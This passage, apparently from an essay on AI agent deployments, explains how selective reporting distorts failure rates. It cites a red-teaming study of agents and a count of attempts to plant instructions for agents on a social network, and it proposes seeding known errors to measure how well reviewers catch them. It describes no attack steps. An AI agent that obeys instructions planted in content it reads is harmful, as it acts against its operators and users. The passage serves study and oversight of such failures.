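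Differences in reporting can make it look as if most errors spread when few do. Suppose teams make 1,000 errors, contain 990 and let 10 spread. If operators publish half of the errors that spread and one in 500 of those they contain, the public record will have five spreading errors and about two contained ones. Readers would conclude that about 70% of errors spread, when the true share is 1%.

*Agents of Chaos* has this kind of bias by design, because Shapira and colleagues encouraged people to break the agents. They describe eleven cases of failures and other notable behaviour, and five in which an attack or test did not go as they had expected. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so these numbers do not give a failure rate. Similarly, Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.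 That count does not measure how many agents obeyed.

Companies also have a reason to publish successes. Anthropic reports embarrassing failures as well as gains, but it sells the models and chooses which results to release. Closely connected teams are still rare outside coding, so there are few deployments to study.

Operators' reports would be much more useful if they included the number of runs, the errors found, how many of those another agent had already used, and the resulting losses. They would also need to include results from a single agent on similar work. The reports would still omit errors that nobody finds, but planting known errors can help estimate how many there are. Reid and colleagues recommend this method for testing human reviewers. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If they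 also catch 18 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 20, of which two got through. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case more than two got through.
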